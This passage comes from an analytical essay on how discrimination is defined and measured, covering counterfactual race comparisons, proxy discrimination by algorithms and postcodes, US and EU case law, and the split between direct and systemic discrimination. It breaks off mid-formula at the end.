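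For the same reason, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question a 2022 study in which Johann Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their case files were similar. Gaebler and colleagues concluded that race had little effect on charging, but said their result did not cover the cumulative effects of discrimination at earlier stages, such as arrest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that earlier discrimination cannot be set aside, because it has helped give race the meaning that prosecutors now perceive.

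They are right that identical files need not look identical to the person reading them. How differently prosecutors read them is an empirical question, and the answer will vary. A prosecutor who glances at a file for a few seconds may never ask whether the number of arrests is surprising. Similar charging rates would still show that prosecutors did not respond to race in a way that changed the result for people with these files, but they cannot establish that treating those files alike was fair.

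### Controls that remove the racial cues

If people infer race from many features at once, researchers who match those features may also weaken the very perception they want to study. Rose, an economist, builds a simple model of this. A decision-maker sees a person's characteristics, *X*, and forms an impression of their race, *r*(*X*), on a scale from 0 to 1. The decision-maker then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

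*U*(*a*, *r*(*X*), *X*).

The characteristics appear twice in this formula. A criminal record may affect a judge's decision directly, because the law makes it relevant, and indirectly, because the judge sees people with records as "more Black". Rose defines discrimination, whether taste-based or statistical, as acting on the impression of race. The effect of that impression is difficult to separate from the direct influence of the characteristics.

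Economists often try to isolate the effect of race by comparing Black and white people who have the same education, test scores and other characteristics. If the gap in outcomes shrinks after adding these controls, they usually conclude that less of it was due to discrimination. Rose points out that the controls may also make the two groups seem less racially different. An employer may see less racial difference between an Emily and a Latisha who both graduated from Harvard with top honours in mathematics than between two random people with those names.

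Rose tested this with a US survey that recorded people's wages in 2011, when they were in their late twenties and early thirties. Interviewers had rated respondents' skin shade from 1 (lightest) to 10, and other people had guessed respondents' race from recordings of them. Rose compared the wage gaps between 1,905 Black and white respondents before and after controlling for sex, age, region, education and scores on an aptitude test.

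| Gap between Black and white respondents | No controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|
| Log wages | 0.248 | 0.047 |
| Skin shade (10-point scale) | 4.29 | 4.10 |
| Share of listeners who heard a Black speaker | 28 points | 11 points |

The controls removed about 81% of the wage gap, but they also removed more than half of the gap in how listeners classified people's speech. Rose calculates that if speech determines perceived race, the true reduction in the wage gap is 40% smaller than it appears. Dividing the wage gap by the speech gap gives 0.87 without controls and 0.42 with them, a reduction of 51%. This is about 37% smaller than 81%, close to Rose's figure.

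The 40% figure depends on the assumption that speech alone determines how employers perceive race. If skin shade does instead, the controls hardly changed what employers saw, and Rose's correction is only 5%. (His published estimates imply about 1%.) Employers presumably notice both, among other things. Speech might also affect wages directly, for instance in jobs that involve talking to customers. The 40% is therefore best read as an illustration of how large the problem could be, not as an estimate of hidden discrimination.

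Names raise the same problem. Rose describes a study of the names Bria and Tamika by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis. According to birth records, about 80% of the babies with each name are Black, but mothers of Brias are nearly four times as likely as mothers of Tamikas to have had some college education. Close to 90% of the people Gaddis surveyed associated the name Tamika with being Black, while fewer than 30% made that association for Bria.

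This makes it harder to separate race from class in audits. Researchers who worry that employers read "Lakisha" as poor might use the name "Bria" instead. If the gap in callbacks then disappeared, employers might have been responding to class all along, or they might not have realized that Bria was Black. Rose recommends measuring how employers perceive each name, so that researchers can tell these explanations apart. Bertrand and Mullainathan did part of this by first testing their names on the public, but their comparison of Leroy with Jamal would be more convincing if we also knew how strongly employers associate each name with being Black.

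### When the employer gets race wrong

An employer can also be mistaken about someone's race. Singh and Wodak (2024) use such mistakes in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?* to argue that a victim's actual race does not explain why anyone discriminates against them.

Singh and Wodak compare two cases in which an employer sees the name Jamal on an application, assumes that the applicant is Black and rejects him. Jamal is Black in one case and white in the other. They argue that the employer discriminates in both, since the same prejudice leads to the same rejection. In the second case, the employer rejects Jamal because of a belief that he is Black, not because of his actual race.

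In both cases the employer believes that Jamal is Black. If that belief is enough to explain the rejection of the white Jamal, the fact that the other Jamal really is Black adds nothing to the explanation. Singh and Wodak also argue that people's reasons for acting depend on what is in their minds. They imagine Rodrigo, who at four o'clock gets ready to drive to the airport because his aunt's flight is due at five. Five minutes later the airline announces a delay, but Rodrigo does not see the message. His reason for going is still the same, although the flight is no longer due at five. Likewise, the two employers have the same reason for rejecting Jamal, whatever his race is.

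US courts disagree about whether discrimination law protects people whose national origin others have misperceived. Nathanial Burrage, a Black employee of FedEx, sued because co-workers had harassed him by calling him "the Mexican". He was not Mexican, and the court sided with FedEx, holding that the law did not cover him. Other courts have protected people in his position.

Weinberger, by contrast, is inclined to think that a causal model of discrimination should usually require the perception to be accurate, because mistakes are not typical of discrimination in a society where people identify one another's race fairly reliably. On this view, an employer who rejects a white applicant in the mistaken belief that he is Black has not racially discriminated against him, an implication Weinberger acknowledges is controversial.

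Singh and Wodak have the stronger argument about what explains a single decision. Their case is not unusual in the research. The applicants in the résumé experiment were fictitious, so none of them had the race that employers perceived, but employers still treated them differently.

Singh and Wodak's argument also helps defenders of causal methods, because it suggests that researchers can explain a rejection without changing anyone's race. But it does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's question about what the employer's belief that Jamal is Black consists of. If the belief includes assumptions about Jamal's school and neighbourhood, a researcher still has to decide which of them to vary. Singh and Wodak conclude only that discrimination is a poor argument for thinking that races are real, and do not claim to have shown that they are unreal.

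### Where the two sides still disagree

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, Weinberger, Rose, and Mossé and colleagues all accept that a researcher needs moral assumptions to conclude from data that discrimination occurred. Their agreement leaves open which facts should change along with a person's race or sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), for example, the Supreme Court had to decide whether an employer who fired a man for being gay had discriminated because of sex. The majority compared him with a woman who was attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenters compared him with a woman who was attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

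Both sides could agree on every fact about the employer. Mossé and colleagues suggest that a model could treat conformity with expectations as part of gender, so that changing a conforming man into a nonconforming one counts as a change of gender. This makes the majority's result easy to express but does not give the dissenters a reason to adopt the model.

People also disagree about how much the causal comparison contributes once the moral choices are made. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann fear that courts will treat experts in statistics as experts in justice, and that moral disagreements will pass for technical ones. In the Harvard admissions case, both sides' experts spoke of racial "tips" and "penalties" without defending the baseline from which they measured them. Weinberger replies that the law needs the comparison. The law generally lets an employer reject people out of brute dislike, so a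 court has to be able to tell dislike from racial discrimination. If the employer would have treated an applicant the same way whatever her race, her complaint of racial discrimination is hard to sustain.

These positions are partly compatible. The comparison can rule out an explanation, as it would if employers called back applicants named Emily and Lakisha equally often, but a court still needs a moral argument about whether it is the right comparison. Such comparisons are most useful where people already agree on what should count, as most agree that a name on a résumé should not. They are much less useful for deciding whether prosecutors should read two arrest records in the same way.

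The deepest remaining disagreement is about what should be different in the imagined alternative. Mossé and colleagues distinguish *attribute discrimination*, in which the person would have fared better if she had been another race in society as it is, from *norm discrimination*, in which she would have fared better if the social norms that make up race had been different. Suppose a bank rejects a Black applicant for having too little wealth, and would have rejected a white applicant with the same wealth. If we hold wealth fixed, she has not suffered attribute discrimination, but she may still have suffered norm discrimination if her family would have been richer in a society that had never ranked people by race.

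Mossé and colleagues regard both attribute discrimination and norm discrimination as causal claims. Critics of the causal approach could accept norm discrimination as a version of their own view, since it is close to what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want constitutive diagrams to reveal. But the two claims need very different evidence. Researchers can test for attribute discrimination by sending out more résumés. Nobody can rerun a country's history with different racial categories, so a claim of norm discrimination has to rely on historical research and comparisons between places and periods, which are much more open to dispute.

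## When a decision that never uses race is still based on race

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a program on twenty years of loan records, which include postcodes but nothing about race or skin colour. The program learns that people in one postcode have often defaulted, and the bank starts to reject applicants who live there, most of whom belong to a racial minority. An audit that varied only the names on applications would find no difference in the program's decisions, because the program isn't given names. Many people would still suspect the bank of using the postcode as a proxy for race, and whether they are right depends on what makes a feature a proxy.

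### Why deleting race is not enough

American programmers usually leave race out of the data, partly because discrimination law discourages them from using it. According to *Race-Aware Algorithms*, scholars now broadly agree that omitting race does not prevent discriminatory effects. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call the problem "redundant encodings", meaning that the remaining data still contain the removed information.

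The bank could delete postcodes too, but the program would then rely on whatever predicted default next best. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that this is bound to happen when a protected trait helps to predict an outcome and nothing else in the data captures the same information more directly. An insurer's program that has no genetic test results or family histories can use television viewing, spending and location instead. It needs no theory of why these matter, because it tries many combinations of features and keeps those that predict claims.

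Programmers also can't rely on intuition to find the features they should delete. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that online purchases or location data may be more closely correlated with race than income or zip code is. If the bank deleted everything correlated with race, it would lose income, education and work history, and with them most of its ability to recognize good borrowers in any group. It therefore has to choose which correlated features count as proxies for race, and there is no agreed definition to guide it. US courts have treated location and ancestry as proxies, but have declined to do the same for pending criminal charges or certain hairstyles strongly associated with Black Americans.

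### Predictive power that comes from the trait

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination by why a feature is useful. Suppose the law barred life insurers from using genetic information, as US federal law already bars health insurers and employers. A life insurer's program charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns to give African Americans better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. If the insurer knew everyone's genetic risk, membership would not improve its predictions, so Prince and Schwarcz conclude that membership is a proxy for genetic risk.

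They do not think it is a proxy for race, even though the customers paying the higher price would be mainly Black. Among people of the same race, membership would predict claims just as well.

The bank can apply the same test by comparing people of the same race who live in different postcodes. Suppose it has 100 applicants from North, 80 white and 20 Black, and 100 from South, 20 white and 80 Black. The table gives three invented possibilities.

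| What predicts repayment | Repay in North | Repay in South | Gap | Gap among people of the same race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Race only | 76% | 64% | 12 points | None |
| Both | 82% | 68% | 14 points | 8 points |

Hellman takes Prince and Schwarcz to mean that a feature is a proxy only if *all* its predictive power comes from its correlation with the trait. By that definition, the postcode is a proxy only in the second row. She objects that real postcodes also indicate wealth and income, so the definition misses a case that many people would call redlining.

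But Prince and Schwarcz wrote that the usefulness must derive "at least in part" from the effect on the protected group. By that wording, the postcode is also a proxy in the third row, where 6 of the 14 points disappear once we compare people of the same race. This answers much of Hellman's objection but creates another difficulty. Many features correlated with race will owe some small part of their predictive power to it, so someone has to decide how large that part must be before a feature counts as a proxy.

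The test's answer about a feature also depends on what the feature is used to predict. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) criticises a similar definition from the US Federal Reserve for this, and proposes measuring how closely a feature is related to group membership regardless of what it is used to predict. That would help a programmer screening data before deciding what to build. But this dependence seems right for judging a particular decision, because a postcode might stand in for race when a bank predicts default and simply measure distance when an employer predicts commuting time.

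The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor have suggested a way to keep the postcode while removing the part of its influence that comes from race. The bank includes race when it trains the program, so that the program can estimate the effects of race and postcode separately. When the bank scores applicants, it gives them all the same value for race, the average across all applicants. In the third row, the predicted repayment rates would become 79% for North and 71% for South, so the postcode would count for 8 points instead of 14. The method requires data on race, so a bank that tries to be fair by not knowing its applicants' race can't use it.

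A bank's decisions could also fall outside Prince and Schwarcz's definition if the bank collected more information. They distinguish traits that cause an outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does, from traits that are useful only because they indicate something else. If a job requires height and the employer does not know how tall applicants are, a program may favour men, or people with viewing habits like men's. It is less likely to do so once it has data on height.

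Race probably predicts repayment mostly in this second way, by indicating savings, secure work and relatives who can help in a crisis. A bank that measured these things directly might no longer use a proxy for race, but it could still reject as many Black applicants as before. On the irrationality account, this bank has improved because it judges people on better evidence, but on the structural account it has improved little, since differences in family wealth are among the main lasting effects of redlining.

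### Past discrimination and present intent

In *The Hard Proxy Problem*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) asks what it means to say that a program decides on the basis of protected features when it has only innocuous ones. She looks for the answer in history. She also borrows from the philosophy of mind and language, where "intentional" can mean "about something" as well as "deliberate". A postcode can be about race even if nobody meant it to be.

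As Hellman reports the theory, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against their group. The postcode the bank uses plausibly qualifies, because discrimination helped determine who lives there and how much wealth they have. Membership of a support group does not qualify as a proxy for genetic risk, because people with an inherited disease would seek one another out even in a society that had always treated them well.

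The Facebook group in Prince and Schwarcz's example is a more complicated case because it exists to improve African Americans' access to testing. If their access is worse because of past discrimination, membership in the group could count as a proxy for race under Johnson's theory. Prince and Schwarcz deny that it is a proxy.

On Johnson's view, a feature can be a proxy for race even if it doesn't correlate with race today. Imagine that a once redlined neighbourhood now has the same racial mix as the rest of its city, but its houses are still worth less because lenders refused loans there for years. A bank that marks down applicants from this postcode would be using a proxy for race, on her view, although it would reject the neighbourhood's white and Black residents equally often. Johnson's theory therefore covers a lasting effect of injustice that no test for correlation with race could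 find. It also stretches the ordinary meaning of "proxy", since nobody could use this postcode to guess who is Black.

US constitutional law relies on intent instead. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a lifetime preference for veterans in state civil service jobs. The military excluded women from most positions at the time, and almost 98% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" that effect.

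On this view, neither the bank nor the insurer uses a proxy. The lenders and insurers who drew lines around Black neighbourhoods in the mid-twentieth century did use one, because they chose those areas to avoid Black customers. The Court drew a similar distinction in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), where an employer fired a man shortly before he qualified for a pension. Pensions depended on years of service, which correlate with age, but the Court treated the two as separate. It added that an employer who targeted workers with a certain pension status because it assumed they were old would be using a proxy for age.

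An intent test is appealing because it limits blame to people who targeted a protected group, but nearly everyone who uses software to make decisions would pass it. A bank that never checks its program's racial effect doesn't intend that effect, and a bank that checks, regrets the effect and keeps using the program can say it acted in spite of the effect.

### Why the choice depends on a theory of discrimination

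Hellman thinks people use the word "proxy" in all the ways these theories describe, so examples alone cannot show which theory is correct. Johnson tests her theory partly by asking whether a case feels morally dubious, but Hellman suspects that such feelings reflect whether we ought to treat the feature *as if it were* the protected trait. Hellman thinks this is also what we want to know. If a postcode is a proxy for race in this sense, a bank that uses it needs as strong a justification as a bank that uses race. The bank might occasionally have one, so using a proxy is not necessarily wrong.

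Hellman argues that we have to know what discrimination is before we can decide when a feature deserves this treatment. Everyone agrees that it means treating someone worse *because of* a trait, but "because of" may refer to the decision-maker's own reasons or to what caused the decision. In her example, Jack sincerely rejects race as a consideration but unconsciously rates Jamal as less qualified because Jamal is Black. Jack has discriminated by race if "because of" refers to causes, but not if it refers to his own reasons.

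On the reasons view, something counts as a proxy only if someone chose it on purpose. A program has no reasons of its own, so it will hardly ever use a proxy in this sense. The causes view is compatible with the theories based on prediction, history and intent. To choose among them, we have to ask why the law protects the trait.

Hellman answers with her view that discrimination by race or sex tends to demean people. She applies it to a program that marked down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two women's colleges. People know that these are women's colleges, so excluding their graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women, and she counts attendance as a proxy for sex. She does not count a university's preference for applicants whose parents have no degree as a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students, because it expresses nothing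 like what a racial preference does. She leans towards calling the bank's postcode a proxy for race, since people associate refusing loans by area with race.

Prince and Schwarcz think laws against using genetic information aim mainly to prevent certain outcomes, such as a person finding it harder to get a job after a troubling test result. If so, it hardly matters what a higher price for members of the Facebook group expresses. People with a high genetic risk pay more, which the law was meant to prevent, so the insurer should have to treat membership like a test result. Someone who thinks the law protects race to reduce racial stratification could make the same argument about the postcode.

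Hellman's framework explains why people who agree about the facts of a case still disagree about proxies, but her own version of it is less secure. Her causal definition depends on someone *perceiving* the trait, and the bank's program doesn't perceive anyone's race. To include the bank, she relies on a looser causal chain in which race influences where people live, which in turn influences their score. Chains like this run through income, schooling and almost everything else a bank might use, so she has to rely almost entirely on her test of what a decision expresses to separate proxies from other factors. Suppose a program identified women from an obscure mixture of shopping habits as accurately as from a Wellesley degree. The mixture would express nothing to anyone, so by her test it would probably not be a proxy.

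### Acting on race itself

In each of these theories, race and the postcode are separate things that have to be connected. Hu (2024) rejects that separation in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* On the view she calls thick constructivism, belonging to a race means occupying a certain social position on the basis of bodily traits such as skin colour. Statistical regularities about where people live, how much they own or how often the police arrest them show what that position is. She argues that because "races just are social positions", someone who acts on the correlations that make up the position acts on race.

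The theory makes the idea of a proxy unnecessary in the bank's case. If being Black in an American city partly means living where banks have not wanted to lend, a bank that rejects people for living there is responding to part of what makes them Black.

US legal history offers some support for this. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who applied for citizenship when the law reserved naturalization for white people and people of African descent. An appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Punjab, was white. The Court answered no in 1923. The judges used caste, religion, ancestry and birthplace to decide what race Thind was, so these features helped define his race rather than merely correlating with a racial fact that already existed. The article makes a similar objection to Pope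 and Sydnor's method, because a bank cannot cleanly separate race from its other data if some of those data have helped to define race.

Whether a decision is based on race depends partly on which regularities make up the position. Black Americans probably buy less sunscreen than white Americans, but a shop that sent sunscreen coupons to past buyers would hardly be acting on race. Hu can exclude this case because the position consists of social relations, and little about how other people treat Black Americans depends on sunscreen. Her work with Kohler-Hausmann on constitutive diagrams suggests a rough test, which is to ask whether being Black would mean something different if the correlation disappeared. It would if residential segregation ended, but not if everyone bought the same amount of sunscreen.

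The test works less well for the features that banks use most. If Black Americans were no longer poorer on average than white Americans, being Black would surely mean something different. By this test, every bank that considers income acts on race, even when it rejects a poor white applicant. Hu could accept this, because an employer who throws out applications from people named Jamal acts on race even if one of the Jamals is white, and a bank that rejects white residents of a mostly Black postcode may do the same. But most lending would then be based on race under the theory, and we would need a separate moral argument to tell which lending is wrong. The test can rule out features that have nothing to do with social position, but it does not settle the disputes over proxies such as income, credit scores and arrest records.

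Hellman sees a practical way around part of the problem. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, the employer in her view owes the same justification whether using a wheelchair is part of being disabled or a proxy for it. Her solution also covers genetic risk, which is not a social position and cannot be addressed by a theory of race. It does not resolve the disagreement about features that Hu would count as part of race but Hellman would not count as proxies.

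### How US law separates treatment from impact

American courts usually treat this as a question of causation. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court read "because of" sex as but-for causation, the legal term for the counterfactual test. An event can have many but-for causes, so an employer cannot avoid liability by naming another one.

The Court applied the same standard to contracts in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). A company owned by the Black entrepreneur Byron Allen had sued Comcast for refusing to carry its television channels, and Comcast blamed weak demand and limited capacity. The company sued under Section 1981, a law dating from 1866 that gives people of all races the same right to make contracts. The Court held that anyone who sues under this law must show that race was a but-for cause of their loss.

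A loan is a contract, so a rejected borrower who sued the bank under Section 1981 would face this test. The program would give her the same score if only her race were different, but she might have got the loan if she had been white and had therefore grown up and bought a home elsewhere. The but-for test does not settle which of these counterparts to compare her with, the same choice Hu raised with Jamal and Greg. A court that holds everything except race the same, as the judges in *Carson* proposed, will find for the bank.

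An exception in employment law does not fit the counterfactual account well. Since 1991, an employee can establish a violation of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, by showing that race was a *motivating factor*, even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. (The employer then does not have to pay damages.) Changing the employee's race would not have changed the result, yet the decision still counts as discrimination under the law. The rule fits the reasons view better because it concerns what the employer took into account. In *Comcast*, the Court declined to extend the rule to Section 1981.

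None of this helps much when a program makes the decision. In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, Swisher describes Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, who applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software. He was rejected for every one, sometimes by an email sent at two in the morning. In 2024 a federal court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, but his disparate impact claims were still pending when Swisher wrote in 2026.

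The difference between disparate treatment and disparate impact can therefore decide a case. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note that several social scientists and Supreme Court Justices define disparate treatment as an outcome caused by race. On that definition, an effect that passes through a diploma requirement or a postcode would be disparate impact.

Kohler-Hausmann's criticism of the counterfactual model counts against drawing the line this way. To separate the effects of race from other effects, we have to know what race includes, and she thinks the model reduces race to its visible signs. She begins with a 2015 case about traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina. The judge excluded a study because its two observers had no fixed standard for deciding which drivers looked Hispanic, and he implied that identifying Black drivers posed no such difficulty. If race includes social position,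 an effect that passes through the postcode may be an effect of race. We cannot tell from a causal diagram which description is right, so we have to draw the line between treatment and impact using a moral view about what banks and employers owe people.

Disparate treatment and disparate impact claims both involve causation. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims about housing but, as Xiang (2021) observes, required a "causal connection" between the defendant's decision-making and the unequal outcome. Disparate treatment requires that race lead to the decision, while disparate impact requires that the policy lead to the racial gap. A court can still separate the two by asking about intent, as in *Feeney*, so Kohler-Hausmann's argument is a bigger problem for the causal definition than for the distinction.

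Swisher thinks disparate impact law is also hard to apply to software, because plaintiffs have to identify the practice that harmed them and a program may combine a hundred features. He is right that this is hard, although Title VII lets a plaintiff challenge a whole process if its elements cannot be separated. He proposes measuring mutual information, which is how much we can learn about someone's race from their classification, and presuming discrimination when it exceeds a set level.

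The level would be hard to choose. The lender in the earlier examples approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B. Under the federal four-fifths guideline for employers, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, and group B's rate is only 57% of group A's. Yet the lender's decisions contain just 0.07 bits of information about group membership, out of a possible 1. A level that sounded strict could let this lender pass. Mutual information also doesn't show why decisions and group membership are related, which is what the theories of proxies disagree about.

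### The Harvard ruling and the retreat from disparate impact

In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not give applicants an advantage because of their race. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that universities could still consider an applicant's own account of how race had affected their life. He also warned them against using essays to restore the system the Court had struck down, writing that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly."

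The ruling did not settle whether a university may choose a neutral criterion in order to admit more Black students. Hellman argued in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* that existing doctrine supports both answers. Courts have told universities not to use race where neutral means would achieve diversity, which suggests that neutral means are allowed. But under *Feeney*, a neutral policy is suspect if officials adopt it because it will disadvantage a racial group. White and Asian American families challenged a plan under which Boston's selective public schools gave out most places by zip code. A federal appeals court upheld the plan, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2024.

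The Trump administration took the stricter view. In a memorandum of July 29, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told organizations that receive federal money that neutral criteria such as "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting could be unlawful proxies. According to the memorandum, these criteria are unlawful if an organization designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected trait. The memorandum is guidance and does not bind courts, but an organization that ignores it risks a dispute over its funding.

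Meanwhile, the administration was withdrawing from discrimination cases that did not involve intent. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided to close its pending disparate impact complaints. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing such liability from its fair lending rules, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its regulations for organizations that receive federal funds.

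An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the *Inclusive Communities* ruling still covers housing, so people can sue even if federal agencies will not. In August 2025, a man named Harper sued the radio company Sirius XM, alleging that its hiring software screened out Black applicants by using zip codes, schools and work histories.

These policies treat the same postcode differently. A university that favours applicants from a mostly Black postcode to increase diversity is using an unlawful proxy, according to the Justice Department. A bank that rejects applicants from that postcode because its program found a pattern faces less risk of federal enforcement than before. These positions are consistent if discrimination depends on intent. On the structural account they are backwards, because the bank's policy deepens racial stratification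 and the university's is meant to reduce it.

If thick constructivism is right that acting on a postcode is acting on race, both the bank and the university may be guilty of disparate treatment. US courts apply the same strict standard to racial classifications whether they help or harm a disadvantaged group. A court that accepted Hu's theory of race but not her wider view of discrimination could therefore use that theory to strike down the policies that structural theorists tend to favour.

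### Postcodes in European law

European Union law also separates direct from indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Direct racial discrimination is almost never justifiable, so a company benefits greatly if its rule is classed as indirect.

Intent matters less to this classification than it does in the United States. EU courts treat rejecting a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination, whatever the employer thinks of women, since only women are affected. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of case inherent direct discrimination and proposes two tests for finding it in algorithms. One is whether a feature can act as a proxy for the protected trait, and the other is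 whether the system uses it as one.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a neighbourhood rule in *CHEZ* (2015). In the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, an electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where customers could not read them, and at ordinary height elsewhere. It said people in the district tampered with meters. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin, and that otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination, which the company would have to justify. Anelia Nikolova, who brought the complaint, ran a shop in the district and was not Roma. The Court allowed her to bring a claim because the company had treated her the same way as her Roma neighbours.

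## What each kind of measure records and leaves out

Researchers in Dupnitsa who changed only a customer's ethnic origin would have found no discrimination, because the company put every meter in the district out of reach. They would have found a large difference if they had compared Roma customers with everyone else in the town. Some economists now try to record both results in a single calculation.

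### Direct and systemic discrimination

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) divides discrimination into two parts. *Direct discrimination* is treating two people differently because of their group when everything else the decision-maker can see about them is the same. The résumé experiment measured this. *Systemic discrimination* is the gap that arises because other people's direct discrimination has changed what the decision-maker sees. For example, a teacher's bias may lower a student's grades, which an unbiased employer then takes at face value.

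*Total discrimination* is the sum of the two. To measure it, a researcher picks a starting point and compares members of both groups who were equally qualified at that point. Let *μ*(*w*) be the average result for the white people in this comparison and *μ*(*b*) the average for the Black people. Let *μ̃*(*b*) be the average the same Black people would get if the decision-maker judged them by the rule applied to white people. Then

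*μ*(*w*) − *μ*(*b*) = [*μ*(*w*) − *μ̃*(*b*)] + [*μ̃*(*b*) − *μ*(*b*)].

The left side is total discrimination, the first bracket is the systemic part and the second is the direct part.

The lender in the earlier example approved everyone with at least a 0.6 chance of repaying, which came to 70% of group A and 40% of group B. Suppose 30 of the 60 people in group B with a 0.4 chance would have had a 0.8 chance if earlier employers and lenders had not turned them away because of their group. Without that exclusion, the lender would have approved 70% of both groups. The lender applied the same rule to everyone, so the direct part of the 30-point gap is zero and the systemic part is the whole gap.

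This result holds only if the two groups had the same prospects before the exclusion and the 30 applicants lost a 0.8 chance because of it, which nobody can observe. The people who turned them away must also have done so because of their group, since Bohren and colleagues trace systemic discrimination back to direct discrimination somewhere else. Finally, the exclusion must not have helped group A. If 10 people in group A owe their good prospects to jobs that employers refused to group B, then perhaps only 20 people in group B lost theirs, and the other 10 points are group A's gain.

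The researcher also has to decide which earlier decisions to include. If lenders caused 10 of the 30 cases and employers caused 20, a researcher who studied only lenders would find 10 points of systemic discrimination and treat the other 20 as a difference that applicants brought with them. The loan example gives three different totals, depending on where the comparison starts.

| Starting point | People compared | Gap in approval |
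|---|---|---|
| The loan application | Those with the same estimated chance of repaying | 0 points |
| Actual repayment | Those who would repay | 25 points |
| Before the exclusion | Everyone in each group | 30 points |

A defender of the single threshold would choose the first row, ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS resembles the second, and a structural theorist would probably choose the third. Bohren and colleagues do not say which is correct, but they ask researchers to state their choice, because people who measure from different starting points may mistake this difference for a disagreement about the facts.

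They also distinguish two ways earlier discrimination can harm people. It may make them look worse than they are, as when someone who could repay a loan has no credit history because banks would not lend to her. It may also reduce what they can do, as when low pay leaves someone unable to repay. Better information about applicants can correct the first problem but not the second.

### How a first job affects the next one

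Bohren and colleagues tested these ideas in the car industry, where Kline and colleagues had found the largest gaps in callbacks. They sent employers fictitious applications, some listing no work experience and some listing one previous job. Among applicants without experience, 25.6% of those with white-sounding names got a callback, compared with 13.2% of those with Black-sounding names. Among applicants with experience, the callback rates were 31% and 27%.

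An ordinary audit of experienced applicants would measure only the 4-point gap and miss the people who never got a first job. The researchers estimated how many there were by counting job openings in each area and surveying 107 hiring managers, who said about 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer.

A rough calculation from these figures shows why the number of openings matters. It assumes that each applicant applies for every opening and that each application succeeds or fails independently. With one opening, 14% of white applicants and 7% of Black applicants would get a first job. With eight, the median in the study, about 70% and 45% would. With 50, nearly everyone in both groups would get one. Discrimination in first jobs therefore creates the largest gap in experience where jobs are neither very scarce nor very plentiful. In an area with the median number of openings,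 Bohren and colleagues estimate that about half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring was systemic.

That estimate is less certain than the callback rates because it relies on what managers said they would do and on simple assumptions about how people look for work. It also depends on whether the researcher takes the treatment of Black or white applicants as the standard. Experience raised callbacks by about 14 points for Black applicants and 5 points for white applicants, so missing a first job reduces later callbacks much more under the rule applied to Black applicants. Bohren and colleagues suggest averaging the two possible answers, which is convenient but has no deeper justification.

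In an earlier version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues described an experiment in which hiring managers did not correct for past discrimination even when they knew about it. The managers rated résumés after learning how discrimination had produced the racial difference in applicants' experience. They rated Black and white applicants with the same experience about equally, but they rated typical Black applicants, who had less experience, about 20% of a standard deviation lower than typical white applicants.

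*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) uses ordinary lending records to split the 7.9-percentage-point racial gap in mortgage denials in New York State in 2022. It attributes 1.9 points to a direct effect of race and 6.1 to applicants' finances, mainly their debts relative to income (2.4 points), credit scores (1.6) and incomes (1.4). The 6.1 points would be systemic discrimination in Bohren and colleagues' sense if discrimination had lowered applicants' incomes and credit scores, but a researcher would need evidence about employers and earlier lenders to show that.

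### Asking who ends up better off

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, the economist Kasy (2024) proposes asking how unequal treatment affects people's lives instead of whether it is justified. He imagines a company that uses a program to promote the employees who are predicted to add most to profits. The program predicts that one employee, Lakisha, is likely to have children and that another, Jamal, may have to care for elderly relatives, so the company passes them over. An economist testifies that the program is unbiased because it maximizes profits. Kasy thinks most fairness measures support this testimony, because they define bias as a departure from the decision-maker's own goals.

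His alternative starts with a measure of individual welfare, such as income or health. For each type of applicant *x*, let *d*(*x*) be the chance of approval, *V*₁(*x*) the average value of that person's welfare with a loan and *V*₀(*x*) the average value without one. The value of a lending policy is

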